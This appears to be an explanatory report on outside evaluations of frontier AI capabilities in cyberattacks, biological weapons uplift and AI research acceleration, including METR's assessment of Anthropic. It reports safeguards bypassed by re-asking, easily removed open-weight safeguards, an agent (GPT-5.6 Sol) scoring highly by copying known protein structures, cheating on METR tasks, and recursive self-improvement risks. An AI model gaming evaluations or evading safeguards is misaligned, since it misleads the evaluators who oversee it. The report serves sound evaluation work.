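The gap may be a little smaller than measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the downloadable models. The downloadable models' safeguards barely slowed the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a puzzle, but AISI got round this by asking again. These models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, an attempt at a range with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

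AISI and CAISI next tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American models, which the institutes ran without outer safeguards.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
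| ExploitBench tasks where the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

In ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, including credit for partial progress. The institutes called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

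Kimi K3 was well behind on average, but it finished The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 that AISI had measured for Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Even if a licence forbids misuse, it gives the company no technical means of preventing it.

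Progress on this scale was not obvious a year earlier. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found only a modest improvement over an older DeepSeek model, especially in cyber and mathematics.

In August 2026, Z.ai said that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to warn some defenders, but not enough for organisations that take months to update their systems. Safeguards trained into a model are also often easy to remove once the weights are public.

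### What the tests show about defended networks

AISI judges only that the best models can attack small company networks with weak security once they have access to the network. These limits reflect the design of the ranges. AISI gives the model a starting position inside the network and a goal, so the model does not have to choose a victim or break in. The network is small and contains an attack path designed to work. The ranges record alerts, but there are no defenders to act on them, and the model faces no penalty for setting them off.

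The missing defenders could make a large difference. Suppose that a model always completes all 32 steps of an attack when there are no defenders, and that a security team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The attack would then succeed 0.95³² of the time, or about 19 per cent. But a criminal who attacked ten such companies would still have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. These figures are invented, and a model that tries to avoid setting off alarms might set off fewer than one that has no reason to avoid them. But the example shows that good monitoring could protect most individual companies from such a model and still leave it dangerous.

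Some tests do include a form of defence. CyScenarioBench has simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attack, and Astra succeeded in more than half of its runs. This is better evidence about defended networks than completing The Last Ones, but simulated defenders may be easier to fool than experienced people who know their own systems. OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system show that Astra can break strong individual products, which could give an attacker a way in, but not that it can then move through a large network while a security team looks for it.

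Some real networks are poorly defended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three intrusions by Claude models into such networks. The ranges may already be realistic enough for organisations with security that weak. To test models against better-defended organisations, AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and responses to attacks in progress.

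## What have outside tests found about help with biological and chemical weapons?

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot ask a novice to make a biological or chemical weapon and see whether a model helps. The experiment would be illegal, and a success could kill people. They use substitutes instead, each of which covers only part of the work:

- Knowledge questions test whether a model knows the relevant science.
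- Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask how to fix it.
- In protocol writing, a model or a person writes instructions for a laboratory procedure, and graders judge whether they would work.
- Harmless laboratory tasks call for some of the same skills as dangerous work but use safe materials.

Any of these can be the basis for a trial that compares people who have a model with people who do not, which is the only direct way to measure uplift.

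### Differences, ratios and comparison groups

Researchers express uplift as a difference or a ratio. In an invented example, 5 per cent of novices complete a task without a model and 10 per cent complete it with one, so the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. If the rates were 50 and 55 per cent, the difference would be the same but the ratio would be only 1.1. If they were 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the ratio would still be 2, but the model would add one success for every 2,000 people who tried. Anyone estimating harm therefore needs the difference as well as the ratio.

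Some studies report an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so in the first example they rise from 5/95 to 10/90, an odds ratio of 2.1. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much larger when success is common.

How much a model appears to help also depends on the comparison group. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices succeed with the new model, 9 per cent with last year's model and 5 per cent with internet search, while 40 per cent of trained biologists succeed without a model. The new model then doubles novices' success compared with internet search, adds one percentage point compared with the older model, and leaves novices succeeding a quarter as often as experts. A company could truthfully report any of these three results. Internet search is the right comparison for the total risk that AI adds, and the older model is the right comparison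 for the risk added by the new release. The expert score shows how close novices have come to people who could already do the work.

### Written tests and expert scores

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent on the remaining text-only questions.

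That low score partly reflects the format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists 4 to 10 statements and that the answer must pick out all the true ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). However, o3 was compared with individuals working under a time limit, not with a laboratory team that could discuss a problem for a week.

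AISI has its own private tests in chemistry and biology. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with people who have relevant PhDs or equivalent experience.

| Test | Experts' score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Passed the experts in early 2024; up to 60% above their score by late 2025 |
| Open-ended chemistry questions | 48% | Behind biology but catching up quickly |
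| Troubleshooting | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Passed the experts in mid-2024; almost 90% above their score by late 2025 |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Passed the experts in mid-2025 |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so a score 60 per cent above 38 per cent is about 61 per cent. Language models grade many of the answers, and AISI says checking these graders is still a significant part of its work.

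AISI also had models write protocols and scored them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that the protocol lacked an essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. The laboratory results are stronger evidence than the written scores because they show that graders were not just rewarding plausible writing. Models were weaker at longer design tasks. They could find genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete design.

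In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio compared AI agents with PhD biologists who could also write code and found a similar pattern. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

### Novices working on paper and on computers

A model that beats experts on a test may still be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask it. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested how much models helped 57 novices with eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computer task, either with models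 or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks, and those with models could choose among several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

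An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how far it applies to other people, because ten participants supplied the answers for six of the eight test sets, and some of the 57 had tested language models before.

In one trial, AISI tested whether people without a scientific background could write feasible protocols for recovering a virus from its genetic material, but not whether they could carry them out. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is true only if very few people succeed without a model. If 10 per cent succeeded with the internet alone, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34 per cent succeeded with a model, or 3.4 times as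 many. If 40 per cent did, 76 per cent would succeed with a model, less than twice as many.

### Novices in the laboratory

The first laboratory trials were too small to settle much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a ten-person pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes. Novices attempted a common but complex research procedure with either OpenAI's o1 and the internet or the internet alone. The results leaned towards the group with o1. But with five people in each group, even four successes against one would not be convincing, because chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 10 per cent of the time.

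The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

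The five tasks together used a harmless virus to imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. GPT-5 became available towards the end of the study. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

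| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |

Only nine people completed all the core tasks, four with models and five without. The interval for that result runs from models cutting success to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as the hypothetical rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

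Other results favoured the models. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a fivefold one unlikely, at least for these models and these users.

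The trial's result surprised experts in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to predict the outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

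AISI thinks novices can do more. It wrote in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The link AISI found between use and success may partly reflect motivation, since people who try harder may ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

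### How much the 2025 result still counts

Newer models may avoid the mistakes that held the participants back. Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks to find where the DNA task had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, presented the results in November 2026.

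Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group began their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent (12 in 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 in 56). The lower rate had made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle.

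Bad advice accounted for part of the difference. The 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they handled poorly worded questions badly. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

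The 2025 trial is weak evidence that current models are safe, because the models in it are now several generations old and Anthropic's tests have since found that Claude Fable 5 could give significant help. But the trial still shows that a model can beat most virologists on a written test and give novices little measurable help in a laboratory, so the newer models' higher scores do not prove that they are unsafe.

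Repeating the trial for every release would be impractical. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR, whose staff included one of the trial's senior authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether evaluators are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly. This would work for models that a company can restrict later, but not for those whose weights anyone can download.

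### Can coding agents rebuild biological AI tools?

Besides chatbots, AI help can come from specialised tools that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. Some developers restrict access to these tools because they could be misused. On 26 October 2026, AISI published a study with SecureBio of whether coding agents could get round such restrictions by rebuilding a tool from its published description.

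*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could rebuild three scientific tools. The agents were given each tool's training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper about it. They had no internet access and 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one of the original's functions, as a percentage of the original's score. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

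| Agent | Molecule design (closed-source tool) | ProteinMPNN (protein sequences) | RFdiffusion3 (protein structures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The agents did well on the two simpler tools, at an average cost of $13 to $19 per attempt. Two of the four agents have downloadable weights. An agent could score above 100 per cent without building a better tool, because it was optimising for a single measure that the original tool's designers had no reason to maximise.

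None of the agents clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly by returning known protein structures from a list instead of training a model to create new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60 per cent in its best attempt, but its structures lacked a basic feature found in nearly all of the original tool's structures. The time limit may have been the main obstacle, since the original developers' code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

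The agents may also have benefited from remembering ProteinMPNN, a 2022 tool whose code is public. In 17 of 24 attempts, an automated check found clear or possible signs that they were recalling details of it. There were few such signs for the closed-source tool, so that result is better evidence about restricted tools. But the score for that tool measured only whether the designed molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful. The agents also received training data that an outsider might have to find and prepare. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping code secret does not by itself control access to what a tool can do, and suggest looking at controls on data.

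An attacker might not need to rebuild anything if an agent can operate existing tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND by Lee, Worland and colleagues, tested seven agents and found that they could already choose suitable tools and start using them, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). An attacker with such an agent would not need the expertise for those steps, but producing a working design is much harder than starting a design program.

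### Is hands-on skill still the obstacle?

Those who doubt the danger argue that information was never the hardest part of making such weapons. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting in the Guardian, lists specialised equipment and scarce biological materials among the remaining obstacles. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of present chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to enikos.gr's September 2026 summary of *New York Times* reporting.

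The doubters also point to tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are learned by practice and hard to write down. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think some harmful projects need only the basic skills. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, take part in a yearly competition to engineer living systems.

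The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on practice. But most students have teachers, and about 94 per cent of the novices, who worked alone for eight weeks, failed to complete the three core tasks. The reanalysis shows that some of those failures began with a wrong plan, which a better model could correct.

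The trial cannot resolve the argument about materials and organisation, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. A real group would need to obtain supplies without attracting attention, but might have more people and more time.

Helping a novice past one obstacle can raise the risk even if the others remain. Suppose a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting a workable plan, a 40 per cent chance of carrying it out and a 10 per cent chance of obtaining what it requires. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 2 per cent. A model that always supplied a workable plan would double it to 4 per cent without teaching any laboratory skill. Worried evaluators would be right about the increased risk, even though most attempts would still fail, as sceptics say.

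Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Lentzos's point about amplified expertise suggests the same. The large laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of its main techniques, so its modest result provides little evidence about people with such training. METR wants researchers to begin pilot studies of expert teams, but expects these studies to be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

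## What have outside evaluators found about AI speeding up AI research?

Companies and evaluators treat the ability to speed up AI research as a dangerous capability because it could bring on other dangers before precautions against them are ready. Faster research does not harm anyone directly, as a cyberattack or a pathogen would. For example, a developer might expect that in 18 months it will have a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, and that it needs 12 months to prepare its filters and security. If AI doubled the pace of research and the safeguards still took 12 months, the model would arrive in 9 months, 3 months before they were ready.

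AI research done by AI could also speed itself up, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that if a model takes over a large share of a company's coding and experiments, its successor arrives sooner and takes over more. Each round leaves people less time to check a new model before it helps build the next. In a stock-market filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic warned investors about RSI, writing that it might lose sight of some processes, which could become difficult for any group of people "to understand and control".

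Faster research would also bring the benefits of AI sooner, and could speed up some work on safeguards. But other precautions depend on people outside the company, such as legislators or the staff who update a hospital's software, and they would not necessarily work any faster.

METR has tested whether models do the kind of work that AI researchers do, which requires little more than access to the models. It has also measured whether a company's models are improving faster than before and tried to find out why, which requires access to the company's records and staff.

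### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known test uses software tasks, because success is clear and agents can check their own work. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t lowers the part in brackets by one.

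Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, taken from the same curve. For p to be 0.8, the exponential term has to equal 0.25, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, the task has to be 1.39/0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter than 16 hours, which makes it about 3.2 hours long.

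| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

A company could not rely on this model to finish a task that takes a person two days, since the model would fail half the time. The horizon also does not measure how long the model takes, which may be much less than the human time.

### Why the tasks are running out

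*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last row adds METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
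| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

The long-run rise is far too large to be noise, but the latest figures are much less certain. METR's David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 figure, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Mythos Preview covers about 2.7 doublings, which is nearly a year of progress at the roughly four-month doubling time implied by METR's software tasks.

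Like AISI's cyber puzzles, METR's task set has too few tasks that the best models fail. If its longest tasks take a person 16 hours and the slope is again 0.6, a model with a 64-hour horizon would solve 77 per cent of them, and one with a 256-hour horizon would solve 92 per cent. With ten such tasks, this fourfold difference in horizon would show up as one or two extra successes, and a single faulty task could hide it.

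In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, to try to keep its tests hard enough for new models. Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest tasks. Longer tasks are also slow to prepare. For example, having three people each attempt 20 tasks of 64 hours would take 480 eight-hour working days.

The newer results are still imprecise. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used evidence from METR's tests of public models to conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

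Some objections would remain even if the tasks were longer. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample. METR itself had listed ways its tasks differ from real work: they are scored automatically, they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

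That goes too far, because a model that cannot do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones, and the steady rise shows that models have overcome one obstacle after another. But Witkin's objection is a reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of an AI researcher's job. METR itself has found a similar gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work. According to a summary in its *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark.

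There is also no formula for converting a time horizon into a pace of research. A model that does 16-hour tasks might double a company's pace or barely change it, depending on how much of the research consists of such tasks.

### When Anthropic asked its staff

All of Anthropic's own AI research tests were also close to saturation, according to a company system card cited by the commenter wunan in *wunan's shortform*. Heavy users of the model estimated that it helped them get twice as much done at the median, and more than three times as much on average.

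Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because scores on the tests were near the maximum, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic also used private research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

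In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. There were also no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key area of research.

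METR objected to the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Even if the 16 people surveyed had been a random sample and had all given the same reassuring answer, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

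People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its follow-up study gives only very weak evidence of how much.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had focused on full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal while people still did essential parts of it, and this could also lead to the danger Anthropic was trying to rule out. A survey asking whether a model could replace a researcher would not detect such a speedup.

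The reported gains kept growing, with Anthropic's staff estimating that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic valued having the model as much as having technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour without AI. The post describes this as very unlikely.

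Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR received both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because a company sets such a threshold to gain time before the danger arrives. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic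 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had reached these views during a much larger investigation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of the evidence it saw:

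- Test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them.
- Records of improvements in algorithms, data efficiency and the use of computing power.
- Figures on training compute, staff numbers and which people had contributed to progress.
- Staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time.
- Documents about research that AI had done on its own.
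- About 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked closely with two Anthropic employees who METR believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI was speeding up AI research. Their help probably made the analysis better informed, but it also meant that METR relied on Anthropic's own experts to explain much of what it saw.

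The main public result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

After considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The team still disagreed internally, and it was less sure what the acceleration meant for broader and less well-defined work.

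METR had not expected this result. Each advance in AI tends to take more effort than the last, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi.

The unreleased models had a large effect on the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it added the newer models. Looking only at public models, someone could argue that Mythos Preview was a single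 jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

A jump may still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. dprkay agreed that METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration. The two readings lead to different forecasts because a jump adds to the total only once, while a faster pace adds to it every month. The graph has too few models to tell from the scores alone which reading is right.

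### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic had been adding compute all along, and the rate of increase had not risen enough to explain the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted.

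METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and the extra progress is simply divided in that proportion, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since, so the start of the acceleration is poor evidence that AI caused it. The case for the 80 per cent figure depends on what kept the pace high afterwards, and most of the evidence about that is private.

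Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers.

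Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the whole company would not work 12 times as fast. Suppose that people's work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other half. If AI makes people 12 times as fast but does not speed up the experiments, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54 per cent, of the original time, so the company works about 1.85 times as fast. The proportions are invented, but the example shows how a very large individual gain could be consistent with METR's estimate.

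Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in one of its *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. His argument supports a substantial effect on individuals but doesn't establish how much the company as a whole gains.

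METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high if the index gives too much weight to tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year on the index, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was really 18, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.9.

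The estimate could be too low if growth had sped up again in the most recent months, as some of METR's data suggested. Automating more research tasks would add to that. METR also noted that growth in the index had sometimes understated how much models' effects on real work had grown.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

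METR acknowledged that readers could not assess the evidence themselves and had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Outsiders can examine the benchmark result most closely, but METR probably found other evidence more persuasive.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

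That is a good reason to keep a successful training method secret. It is harder to judge whether it justifies removing most of the key evidence, because outsiders cannot tell how much of what Anthropic removed would have helped a competitor. Zvi wanted fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let some people outside the company see the full version.

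### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires that the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to, and that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner explains that even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. The published estimates of the speedup are all about 2x or lower, but METR's uncertainty ranges extend well above 2x.

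| Estimate | Acceleration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators, for a report covering the period to 15 July |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 | Anthropic's own figures |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Benchmark index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's benchmark result | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark index, with those models |
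| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | All the evidence it saw |
| dprkay's alternative | 1.63, after a jump | METR's graph |

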